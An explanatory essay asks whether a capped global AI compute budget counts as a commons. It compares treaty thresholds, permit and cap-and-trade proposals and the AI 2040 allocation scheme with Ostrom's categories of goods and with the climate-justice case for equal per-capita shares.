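# Is a capped AI compute budget a natural commons or a product of regulation?

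## What would a cap on AI compute limit, and what would there be to divide?

Compute is the computation used to train and run AI systems, and by extension the specialised chips that perform it. Several researchers want governments to limit compute because systems trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because chips are easier to count than ideas. Some of their proposals would cap the total that the world may own or use. Somebody would then have to decide how much each country or company gets.

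In climate policy, some argue that because nobody made the atmosphere, nobody has a stronger claim to it than anyone else, and people should share equally in its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. This argument is harder to apply to compute, because companies design and manufacture the chips, and a cap would itself create at least part of the shortage. Whether the case for equal shares extends to a shortage created by a rule depends largely on what the rule limits, and the proposals differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

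The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that AI chips use. In a training run, a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well. Researchers measure the run's size by the total FLOP it used. Running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference, and it also uses compute.

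AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures the processing performance of all AI-relevant chips in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022. A chip that works three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the total number of operations it performs, measured in FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand H100s about a month and a single H100 about eighty years.

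### Limits on a single run

Most treaty drafts limit the size of each training run but not the number of runs. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

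The agreement would ban new training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

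Suppose that under these rules a Brazilian laboratory gets approval for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. An Indian laboratory can apply for a run of the same size the next day, and so can fifty others, several times each, because the Brazilian run hasn't used up any shared allowance. The rules set the same maximum run size for every laboratory, but they create no pool of compute to divide.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, would limit the compute used in individual training runs, although its title suggests a limit on the world total. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) list it among the training thresholds in their review of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The threshold is 10^21 FLOP, and the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it.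 In a companion paper, Miotti and Wasil propose a higher threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which only a jointly run institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium, could train models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level ability across all fields.) Governments would then disagree about votes and access to results, since the largest runs would be managed jointly and no government would receive its own share of compute.

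Scholefield and colleagues cite other compute thresholds, including those proposed by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI, and those in the European Union's AI Act and the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked. The times in the table also assume 40% utilisation.

| Size of one run | Whose line it is | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
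| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil, lower line | 40 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues, start of monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues; Miotti and Wasil, upper line; Scher and colleagues, ban | 1 month |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 10 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden administration | 8 years |

The strictest and loosest of these thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000. But a country with enough chips could train a thousand models just under any of them without reducing how much compute other countries could legally use.

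### A limit on the total

An aggregate cap covers all runs or all chips together, so whatever one party takes leaves less for the others.

In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published a short proposal for such a cap on its website, Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The views are the author's own, not the Forum's. The proposal borrows the design of the European Union's emissions trading system. A regulator would first define which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds together with other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute for all such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, denominated in units of compute, which they could trade. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the rules.

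The permits are also risk-weighted. Independent evaluators assess a developer's safeguards, and a multiplier based on their findings raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. If the multiplier were, for example, 0.8 for a careful company and 1.5 for a careless one, then for a run of 10^25 FLOP the careful company would need permits for 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the careless one permits for 1.5 × 10^25.

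This makes the word "total" ambiguous. If the regulator issues a fixed number of permits, it fixes risk-weighted compute, the sum of each run's FLOP times its multiplier. Actual compute could rise above the nominal cap if most developers earned multipliers below one. Christoph leaves open whether the cap counts raw or weighted FLOP. On either reading, a permit held by one company is unavailable to the others, so there is still a question of how to divide the permits.

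The scheme handles that problem by auctioning permits to the highest bidders. Countries get no quotas, but the regulator could spend the proceeds on auditors, evaluation facilities and safety-related public goods in places that lack them. Christoph presents this as a way to include middle powers and emerging economies, but they would share in the money rather than the permits, which would most likely go to the few firms that can afford frontier training.

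### Plan A

The most detailed picture of a divided compute total comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the small American nonprofit that also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The group calls its preferred course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?*, a company blog's guide to the scenario's text as of 4 October 2026, reports that the group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at between 3 and 15% (Hamamoto, 2026).

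In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors from each side visit the other's sites, and all new training stops for a time while existing models keep running. Most other countries join, and the members become the Consortium. Training resumes in 2030 on the condition that nearly all AI research is public. By 2032 AI systems and robots are doing so much of the world's work that real output grows by about 50% in a year, and the Consortium begins to ration.

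It confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, which inspectors monitor much as they monitor the data centres, and limits how fast the production of compute and robots may grow. In the scenario's 2032 chapter, the limit is fourfold growth a year, and the American ceiling for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots.

Secondary accounts differ on the rate. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of a podcast interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that nations cap growth at one doubling a year, whereas fourfold growth is two doublings. The compute levels in the scenario are consistent with their summary. Hamamoto reports that the United States, China and the rest of the world split compute and robots 35/20/45. If 5 billion H100-equivalents is 35% of the world's allowance, the total is about 14 billion in 2032, and Hamamoto gives 60 billion as the world's compute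 in 2034. That is slightly more than one doubling a year, while fourfold growth would have led to about 230 billion. The authors have revised the text since July, so the figures may come from different versions, or actual growth may have stayed below the legal maximum.

These ceilings are far above today's levels of compute. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000. The absolute numbers are almost certainly too low. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the American stock would have cost about $34 billion, while the *Blueprint* projects that American companies will spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. But even if the count missed nine chips in ten, the American ceiling for 2032 would be more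 than 400 times the American stock of 2025. Plan A's cap would slow explosive growth in compute but still allow the world far more than it has today.

The compute is then divided in stages, first among states by the 35/20/45 split. Hamamoto quotes the scenario as saying that the 45% for the rest of the world goes "primarily to nuclear powers and countries with datacenters or semiconductor manufacturing". Americans are about 4% of the world's population and people outside both superpowers are nearly 80%, so the allowance per American is roughly fifteen times the allowance per person in that third group. The shares are based on bargaining power rather than on any argument about equal claims.

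Within each state, companies pay for permits. *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, a commentary on a personal blog, describes governments auctioning them, and the term "cap-and-trade" in Rodriguez and Cox's summary implies that holders can resell them. Permits are expensive because they, rather than the machines, are now in short supply. The scenario puts the price of a permit for one robot on the order of $200,000.

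The permit fees remain to be divided. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes a passage in which the American government pays most of its compute and robot permit fees to all American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Each adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and, by Hamamoto's account, about $1 million in 2035. By a rough estimate, robot permits alone could cover the $45,000. If the government sold permits for all 80 million robots at $200,000 each, it would collect $16 trillion, or about $60,000 for each of some 270 million adults.

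People outside the United States receive $1,200 on average in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call this "a concession to political reality" and do not defend it as fair. All these amounts depend on an economic model that they say they are uncertain about, and Hamamoto's first version of the guide, from July, had quite different figures ($25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035). James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that growth of 50% in a year belongs in a realistic scenario. The ratio of payments inside the United States to payments outside it depends less on the model than the amounts do, because it reflects a choice about who gets the fees. It begins at nearly 40 to 1 and passes 100 to 1 within three years.

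### Chips, computation, ceiling, permit

In a scheme like Plan A, "capped compute" can mean four things, and people arguing over who owns it may mean different ones.

The chips are manufactured goods, and each one has an owner who paid for it, but a rule decides which chips count toward the cap. Home computers and games consoles contain processors that could in principle train AI, and Plan A at first leaves them out. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, says that if output of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double, governments might bring that hardware under cap-and-trade, require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or do both.

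Computation is the work that chips do over time. It cannot be stored, since a chip left idle one day does not work twice as fast the next. Christoph's cap limits computation, measured in FLOP within a period, while the Plan A figures are numbers of chips. A company could own a warehouse full of idle processors without exceeding a cap on computation, and it could run its allotted machines day and night under a cap on chips. A regulator could also limit only some computation, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* does by capping only inference.

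Governments set the ceiling of 5 billion H100-equivalents by agreement. They could have set it at 3 billion or 8 billion with the same chips in existence.

A permit is the legal right to own or use part of the compute that the cap allows. Permits and chips can have different owners. A country with no data centres could hold permits and sell them, and a company with ten thousand chips could lack permission to switch them on. Handing out permits equally would therefore take no hardware from anyone, but it would make chips less valuable to companies that had to buy permits to use them.

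The claim that "nobody made it" is false of the chips, and also of the computation, since somebody pays for the electricity and writes the software. If the equal-share argument applies to compute at all, it must apply to the ceiling and the permits, but a rule seems to create both.

### When a cap makes compute scarce

A cap makes compute scarcer only if it is lower than the amount industry would otherwise supply. Chip factories, memory makers and power companies already limit how much compute can be supplied at any moment, and analysts can estimate that limit. Dean, for example, forecasts the world's compute by looking for bottlenecks in this supply chain.

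If industry could deliver 100 million H100-equivalents and buyers would take them all at $30,000 each, permits under a cap of 150 million would be worthless, because there would be enough for everyone who wanted a chip. A cap of 60 million would leave some buyers without chips. Buyers would bid against each other for permits, and if the last one to get a chip would pay $50,000 for it, a permit would sell for up to $20,000, the difference between $50,000 and the chip's $30,000 price. Economists call this difference a scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because supply is limited, and in this example all of it comes from the cap.

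Christoph recounts that regulators of the European carbon market handed out too many permits in the early years, and the price crashed before they tightened the cap. The market had rules throughout, but for a time there was little worth dividing because permits were so plentiful.

A cap on growth can bind in some years and not others in the same way. Plan A's fourfold limit would have no effect in a year when factories could only double their output. It binds in the scenario because AI and robots have made it so fast to build more machines. The cap would also stop binding if a shortage of memory chips pushed production below it. Compute would then become more expensive while permits became worthless, because the law would no longer be limiting supply.

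Limits on training can leave more compute for everyone else. *AI 2040* describes an alternative called Plan S, in which governments halt frontier development and ban research into better algorithms, but existing data centres stay open. Hamamoto reports that the compute available for ordinary use roughly doubles once the chips in those data centres move from training to inference.

### Where governments stand

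As of early October 2026, no aggregate cap on AI compute was in force, and no governments had announced negotiations over one. The nearest precedent is the Biden administration's January 2025 ceilings on chip exports to most countries, which the US government has since rescinded.

Current proposals in the United States mostly ration something other than compute. Byrne (2026) notes in *A Piece of the Machine* that politicians as far apart as Senator Bernie Sanders and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas have called for a halt to new data centres. Such a halt would come close to an unannounced cap on compute, because it would hold down the total without issuing permits. It would also divide that total by letting companies that had already built data centres keep what they had.

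In the meantime, the AI Futures Project has turned to domestic measures. In August it suggested minimum shares of compute that AI companies would devote to particular uses, such as 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to transparent safety work. On 30 September its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told a Senate subcommittee that the leading laboratories use about half of their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. Such rules would divide each company's compute among its uses without setting how much any company or country may have.

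## In what senses could computing power be a commons?

Rules about how a company uses its chips don't settle whether outsiders have a claim on those chips. People who think they do often call compute a commons, a word with at least three meanings. It can mean what economists call a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. It can also refer to common ownership, the moral claim that a thing belongs to everyone, whoever controls it. In the phrase "compute commons", it usually means a shared facility, such as a supercomputer that a public body runs for researchers. Compute could be a commons in one sense and not the others, and only common ownership bears directly on who is entitled to a share under a cap.

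### Ostrom's two tests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how fishers, farmers and herders manage shared resources. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) sort goods by two attributes. Subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Exclusion is how hard it is to keep people from benefiting, whether by physical barriers or by law.

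A doughnut is a private good, because only one person can eat it and a shopkeeper can easily refuse to sell it. A sunset is a public good, because no viewer uses it up and nobody can charge for it. A country club can turn people away, but one member's visit takes little from the others. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource, because farmers downstream lose the water that farmers upstream take, and guarding a canal is expensive. How much one person's use takes from others and how easily people can be excluded are both matters of degree, so some goods fall between these types.

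Hess and Ostrom classify the personal computer, like the doughnut, as a private good, but they classify the mainframe, a large central machine whose processing time many people share, as a common-pool resource. So a resource can be a common-pool resource even if somebody built it. An AI data centre looks more like a mainframe than a personal computer, but a commercial operator meters every customer and can cut off any of them, which makes exclusion easy.

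This is one reason why some researchers want to regulate AI through compute in the first place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identify four properties that make it a practical target:

- Detectability: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.
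- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, can do the same to a customer, and it can expel a hacker once it notices the intrusion.
- Quantifiability: regulators can count chips and measure how fast each type works.
- Supply chain concentration: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

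Computing power can be counted in operations, but equal counts may not be equally useful. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that chips that excel at one task may do much worse at another.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute has the key attributes of a private good. They contrast chips with algorithms, which anyone can copy after publication. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Two people can also use the same algorithm at once, but not the same computing power.

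A cap on computing power is enforceable because people can be excluded from using chips, and that excludability also keeps chips from being a common-pool resource. If people could take computing power as easily as boats take fish on the high seas, few would buy a permit.

Compute permits fail the exclusion test because they exist to keep out people who do not hold one. Fishing quotas and carbon permits fail it for the same reason. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, but someone who holds the right to land ten tonnes of them can exclude everyone else from that right. Applying Ostrom's tests to permits therefore cannot show a difference between compute and the atmosphere. They differ as resources because the atmosphere was open to every polluter before carbon permits rationed it, while the machines rationed by compute permits already had owners who could keep others out.

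The ceiling comes closest to qualifying as a commons. Whatever one state takes leaves less for the others, and how hard it is to exclude users depends on who they are. A government can fairly easily shut down a company on its own territory, but other governments would find it much harder to stop a state with its own chip factories from exceeding its share. Hess and Ostrom describe a similar problem with forests. Many developing countries nationalised forests that villagers had managed for generations, but the governments lacked the money and staff to keep anyone out, so the forests became open to all in practice. A treaty ceiling without inspectors could likewise become open to all.

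### Why a fence does not settle ownership

Hess and Ostrom warn against confusing a type of good with a form of ownership. A common-pool resource may belong to a government, a village, a company or nobody. They use "common property" for any arrangement in which a defined group shares legal rights and may exclude outsiders. An ordinary corporation fits that definition, so TSMC's factories are already common property, but this gives nobody except the shareholders a claim to them.

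Common ownership in the moral sense also does not depend on the two tests. Alaska owns large oil fields and leases them to companies, which can fence off their wells. The state has put part of the revenue into a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The residents' claim to the oil, whether or not it is valid, does not depend on whether the companies can keep others out.

Suppose an oil reservoir lies under two farms. Oil flows towards whichever well pumps faster, so neither farmer can keep the other from draining it, and the reservoir is a common-pool resource. If one farmer buys the other's land, that farmer can easily exclude others, and the reservoir is no longer a common-pool resource. But any moral claim the public had to the oil before the sale remains afterwards. Conversely, an overbooked mainframe that belongs to a university alone can still be a common-pool resource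 if users are hard to exclude and each one's use leaves less for the others.

The fact that companies can lock their data centres is therefore a weak objection to equal claims on compute. Supporters of such claims still need a reason to think that compute belongs to everyone. The equal-share argument's reason is that nobody made the resource, but this could apply only to the ceiling and the permits. Even if the argument succeeds there, it leaves open whether the common owners should divide the resource itself, rent it out and divide the money, or vote on how to use it.

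### Shared machines

Governments have built many shared computing facilities without claiming that compute belongs to everyone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) discusses the National AI Research Resource, an American programme to give researchers access to federally supported computing, and the European Union's EuroHPC. EuroHPC pools publicly owned supercomputers and has offered some of their capacity for AI training since 2024. Lawfare describes a Californian proposal for CalCompute, a public reserve of computing power for startups and researchers.

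The managers of such machines rarely aim at equal shares. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets out plans to steer public compute towards high-impact research and national priorities, with guaranteed access for the government's AI Security Institute. Unequal shares make sense for a research facility, since a historian may need no AI chips and a laboratory modelling proteins may need thousands. Users have a claim because the public body has opened the facility to them, and it may choose them by merit or need.

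The term "public cloud" adds to the confusion. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that it refers to data centres that companies such as Amazon and Alibaba run for profit. The cloud is public in the sense that any paying customer can use it.

The table applies the three senses to the four layers of capped compute.

| Layer | Common-pool resource? | Common ownership? | Shared facility? |
|---|---|---|---|
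| Chips | No: rival, but easy to lock up | Hard to defend: companies made them and buyers paid | Yes, if someone pools them for a group of users |
| Computation | Usually no; possibly on a shared machine with weak rationing | Hard to defend: someone supplies the chips, power and software | Yes, as time on a shared machine |
| Ceiling | Partly: shares are rival, and excluding a state can be hard | Open: no company made it | No: it is a limit, although states may administer it jointly |
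| Permits | No: rival and excludable by design | Open: depends on who has a claim to the ceiling | Only if holders pool them to run a shared machine |

### Minerals, water, energy and land

Compute depends on things nobody made. Chip makers use silicon, which comes from quartz, and various metals. Data centres occupy land, draw electricity and often use water for cooling. Garrido-Merchán cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and could use about 945 by 2030. If everyone owns the natural inputs, perhaps everyone owns part of what companies make with them.

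But a claim on an input is normally a claim to control its use or to be paid for it. People whose aquifer cools a data centre can demand a limit on pumping or a fair price for the water. Once they are paid that price, they have no claim on the computation, just as they would have none on the harvest of a farm that bought the same water. The claimants also differ between inputs. The aquifer matters most to the people of one valley, and governments claim the minerals under their own territory. Adding up these claims gives some people a lot and others nothing, so it doesn't give everyone an equal claim.

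The atmosphere is the input with the strongest case for worldwide ownership, but even there the sums owed would be small. Garrido-Merchán cites an estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted about 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At $100 a tonne, OpenAI would owe the world about $55,000, with or without a cap on compute. Outside estimates put the cost of the training run at several million dollars.

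Permits also become more valuable as manufacturers and data centres use fewer natural inputs, which counts against this argument. In the earlier example, a cap of 60 million H100-equivalents made each permit worth up to $20,000. This raised the total value of permits from nothing to as much as $1.2 trillion, while manufacturers and data centres used materials and power for 40 million fewer chips. A tighter cap would further reduce use of and spending on minerals, water and electricity while raising the price of each permit, so the permits' value cannot simply be the value of those inputs.

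Someone who thinks humanity owns all natural resources could reply that mining companies and utilities never paid the rightful owners. If so, the same is true of the steel in bicycles and the copper in hospitals, and the appropriate remedy would be a general charge on resource use rather than a special share in AI permits.

If electricity rather than law limited the world's compute, natural inputs would matter more, because a claim on energy might then cover much of the scarcity rent. But the permits would be worthless, as they would be if a shortage of memory chips were the limit.

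### Commons as collective decision-making

In his 2026 taxonomy of "commons-governed artificial intelligence", Garrido-Merchán uses "commons" to mean a form of governance in which a defined community pools an AI resource and sets its own rules for access, contribution and benefit, instead of leaving them to a private owner or a regulator. He classifies these arrangements by what they pool (data, compute, models, knowledge or energy) and by how well they carry out eight functions that Ostrom found in long-lasting institutions, such as monitoring members and punishing minor offences more lightly than serious ones.

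Garrido-Merchán agrees with Sastry and colleagues that compute is easy to withhold, and expects this to make a compute commons hard to sustain. He still counts compute as suitable for one, because he requires only that a resource be subtractable in some way that matters for its governance. Ostrom's definition of a common-pool resource also requires that exclusion be difficult. Private goods such as food would meet his looser condition, so his definition distinguishes a commons almost entirely by collective decision-making. He calls the National AI Research Resource a "quasi-commons" because administrators, rather than its users, decide who gets time on the machines.

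He treats the distribution of benefits as a secondary attribute. An arrangement can be a commons whether the gains go to contributors, to all members equally, to the wider public or to a steward. The Consortium in Plan A would plausibly qualify if its member states count as the community, since they agree on their own limits and inspect one another. It would qualify equally with the 35/20/45 split that reflects their bargaining power or with a split by population, so the classification doesn't determine which split a country is entitled to.

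Historical commons were often unequal too. In the draft conference paper *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers*, Thessfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024) criticise writers who treat the commons as inherently fair and cite Ostrom in support. They reply that she studied both where common property worked and where it failed, and did not recommend it as a general cure for poverty or overuse. Their main historical example is medieval England, where villages farmed open fields under shared rules. They write that into the fourteenth century most English peasants were unfree and had no rights of common.

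## How does the argument run from a shared atmosphere to equal shares?

People can hold a resource in common and still share it unequally, so a claim to equal shares needs a separate argument. Philosophers have developed such an argument most fully for greenhouse gases. The shared resource there is the Earth's absorptive capacity, the amount of greenhouse gas that air, oceans and land can take up before warming reaches a chosen level of harm.

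1. Nobody made the Earth's absorptive capacity.
2. Nobody has a stronger claim to it than anyone else.
3. It is scarce and rival. People want to emit more than it can take, and each tonne that one person emits leaves less room for everyone else.
4. When a resource is scarce and rival and nobody has a stronger claim to it, each person may use an equal part.
5. So each person may use an equal part of the absorptive capacity, which means emitting an equal amount of greenhouse gas.

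The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 even without premise 1. Premise 1 supports premise 2, because making something is one of the most familiar ways to get a better claim to it than other people have. But someone might also have a better claim because they need the thing more, have used it for longer, or live on the land where it lies, so a defender of equal shares has to explain why these reasons don't count either.

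People with equal rights to emit can still emit different amounts if they can trade permits. Suppose governments agree that the world may emit 40 billion tonnes in a year and divide the permits equally among 8 billion people, so that each person gets 5 tonnes. Someone who emits 15 tonnes has to buy permits for another 10, and someone who emits 1 tonne can sell permits for 4. How the permits are divided determines who pays whom, but it doesn't change the total.

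### Where the argument came from

An early version of the argument came out of a dispute over how to calculate each country's contribution to global warming. Around 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, published estimates of these contributions. In *Global warming in an unequal world*, the Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) attacked the idea that developing countries should share the blame, calling it environmental colonialism.

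Much of the dispute was about how to divide credit for the oceans, forests and other sinks that absorb part of what people emit. The institute had in effect given each country credit in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the most. Agarwal and Narain divided the credit by population instead.

Suppose two countries have equal populations and emit 9 units and 1 unit, and the world's sinks absorb 4 of the 10. The institute's method holds the first country responsible for 90% of the remaining 6 units and the second for 10%. Agarwal and Narain's method gives each country 2 units of the sinks' capacity, so the first is 7 units over its share and the second has 1 unit to spare, which it could sell under the global system of tradeable permits they proposed.

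According to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, changing the method cut China's share of the blame from 6.4% to 0.57% and raised developed countries' share from 52.6% to 67%. Better data on deforestation raised developed countries' share to 78.5%.

*One World* (2002), by the philosopher Peter Singer, brought the idea to a wider audience. At the time, Americans emitted about 5 tonnes of carbon each per year and Indians about 0.29. A review in One Country describes his image of a village where everyone puts their waste down a giant sink and nobody knows what happens to it. While the sink drains freely, it hardly matters that some households have more waste than others. Once it backs up, each bucketful one household pours in leaves room for one less from its neighbours.

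The image helps explain premise 4. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that people may take things from nature if they leave enough, and as good, for others. As long as the sink drains, everyone meets this condition. Once it is full, a household that takes more than an equal share leaves its neighbours with less than an equal share on average, and they can ask why it should have more.

Singer regards equal claims to the atmosphere as self-evidently fair, at least as a starting point. But as a utilitarian he judges policies by their effects on welfare, and he also recommends equal shares because they are simple enough for governments to agree on. He doesn't think the case against rich countries depends on equal shares. In a later article, *Ethics and Climate Change*, Singer (2006) argues that industrialised nations should be cutting emissions much further on any plausible principle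 of distribution.

Torpman (2020), in *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*, explains the appeal of equal shares by quoting the philosopher John Broome, who finds it obvious that "no one in the world has a stronger claim to this resource" than anyone else. This is premise 2 almost word for word. Defenders often give it little support because it seems so obvious, as McLaughlin (2024), who defends equal shares himself, acknowledges in *Global egalitarianism and climate change*.

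The political theorist Charles Beitz offered a fuller justification in 1979. John Rawls had argued that nobody deserves their inborn talents, so a just society would not let those talents alone determine how well people's lives go. Beitz argued that nobody deserves to be born above an oil field either. He thought the case for sharing natural resources was even stronger than Rawls's case for sharing the rewards of talent, because oil, unlike a talent, isn't part of anyone's body or character.

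Steve Vanderheiden later used a narrower version of Beitz's principle, limited to things outside national borders, to defend equal shares of the atmosphere. Mathie (2022) reports in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims to Terrestrial Sink Capacity?* that Vanderheiden describes the case for equality as largely negative, in that equality is the default and nobody has given a good reason to depart from it. Such a reason would be an objection to premise 2.

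Objecting that the atmosphere belongs to nobody rather than to everybody makes little difference to the argument. If nobody owns the absorptive capacity, nobody can cite ownership as a reason for having more of it, which is all premise 2 requires.

### Need and past use

People in cold countries need more energy to keep warm, which might give them a stronger claim to emit. Yoram Margalioth and Yinon Rudich argued in 2013 that equal shares would in effect tax Canadians for staying warm, because they would have to buy permits from people elsewhere. Torpman answers that Canada is rich enough to buy permits, and that Canadians could cut luxury emissions or switch to nuclear or wind power. Some Canadians are poor, but he considers that a matter for Canada's government.

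This is a good answer for Canada but not for a poor country with cold winters, which would have the same need and less money. For poor countries, Torpman relies mainly on his preferred version of equal shares, which counts what each country has already emitted. Suppose two countries of equal population share a capacity of 100 units, and the first has already used 50 and the second 10. If they ignore the past and split the remaining 40 equally, each gets 20. If they count past emissions, each has a lifetime share of 50, so the first has nothing left and the second gets all 40.

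Under this version, Bangladeshis, who emit about half a tonne each per year, would get considerably more permits than they use. They could sell the rest and spend the money on what they need. Eric Posner and David Weisbach object that some poor countries have high emissions per person and would lose out. Torpman replies that part of the reason their emissions look high is that emissions are counted where goods are made rather than where people use them. If importers were responsible for the emissions of the goods they buy, or shared that responsibility with the producers, the poorest countries would no longer be among the top emitters.

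Counting past emissions seems unfair to people who would get fewer permits because of what their great-grandparents did. Torpman replies that these people still use roads, schools and hospitals that those emissions helped to build. This reply works only for some past emissions, because coal that heated a house in 1920, for example, left nothing for the current residents to use.

### Forests inside borders

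Another objection concerns where carbon dioxide is absorbed. The philosopher Megan Blomfield published it in 2013, and Mathie, who defends equal shares against it, calls it "particularly devastating". Blomfield summarizes it in *Sharing the world's natural resources*, a post for the University of Bristol. She writes that oceans, soils and plants act as sinks for carbon dioxide, while the atmosphere does not, and that most of the soils and plants lie inside states. Brazil could therefore ask for a larger allowance because it has much of the Amazon rainforest, and she thinks international law would support the request.

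This leaves defenders of equal shares with two options, both of which have problems. If they say that people have equal claims to the atmosphere alone, those claims would not amount to equal rights to emit, because emissions also use up forests and soils. If they include forests and soils in the absorptive capacity, as the premises above do, premise 2 is no longer obvious, because Brazilians may have a stronger claim to the part in Brazil.

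The objection affects only part of the total. Roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air, about a quarter dissolves in the oceans, and plants and soils take up the rest. If every territorial claim to plants and soils succeeded and people shared everything else equally, a country with no forests or fertile soil would still have some 70% of an equal share. That would be a large loss, but the country would still get far more than if territory determined everything.

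Mathie considers five reasons why a state might have a special claim to its own land's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide. Two of them concern people's ties to a place. Communities and forests shape each other over centuries, so a forest may be part of a community's identity. Mathie's main reply, taken from the political theorist Chris Armstrong, is that cutting down a forest would harm a community that loves it, but letting the trees absorb a foreigner's carbon dioxide does not.

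Mathie adds that nobody could reserve trees for local emissions, because gases mix in the air. He also doubts that people feel attached to soil eight metres down, although soil holds more carbon than plants and the atmosphere combined. National borders also match identity poorly. For example, a Hungarian who has spent thirty years protecting the Peruvian Amazon may have closer ties to the rainforest than someone who grew up in central São Paulo.

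The argument from self-determination is harder to dismiss, because a state needs some control over its resources to run its courts, schools and hospitals. But Armstrong observes that countries such as Cameroon and Ecuador already do this while emitting less than an equal share, so refusing them an extra allowance for their forests would not threaten their self-determination.

Mathie's own reply is that high emitters might reject an agreement that recognised territorial claims. Such claims would move permits from countries like Qatar, which has the highest emissions per person in the world and almost no forest, to countries like the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has the lowest emissions and a great deal of forest. If the high emitters rejected the whole agreement, unchecked warming would do far more damage to vulnerable states than the loss of some permits. Mathie admits that this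 is not necessarily an argument for equal shares. It would count against them too, since they would also take permits from Qatar.

The claim from improvement is that somebody did make part of the capacity, which would count against premise 1. Countries have planted trees, rotated crops to protect soil and turned down chances to clear land for farming. Armstrong replies that most of the world's forests predate the current citizens, and that nobody can say how much capacity each country had before people began to change it.

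Mathie also replies that if countries could earn permits by improving their sinks, the chance to earn them would depend on where people happened to be born. A Qatari musician who wants to tour the world might gladly earn the extra emissions, but he can't restore a forest at home because there is hardly any to restore, whereas a Brazilian can. Mathie would rather compensate countries in some other form, such as money, for looking after forests. Blomfield's point that conservation rules out other uses of land in Brazil and India would then support paying them for that loss, but not giving them a larger right to emit. People who improve a natural resource can be owed something for their work without owning the resource.

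The last of the five reasons is consistency. States have always kept the oil and coal under their own land, so countries with forests but no oil may feel cheated if the rules change just when forests become valuable. Mathie agrees that they would have a complaint, but says the world could answer it by compensating them for the earlier mistake of letting states keep their oil. He adds that Russia, Canada and the United States have plenty of both forests and fossil fuels, so territorial claims to forests would often reward the countries that had already gained most from oil and coal.

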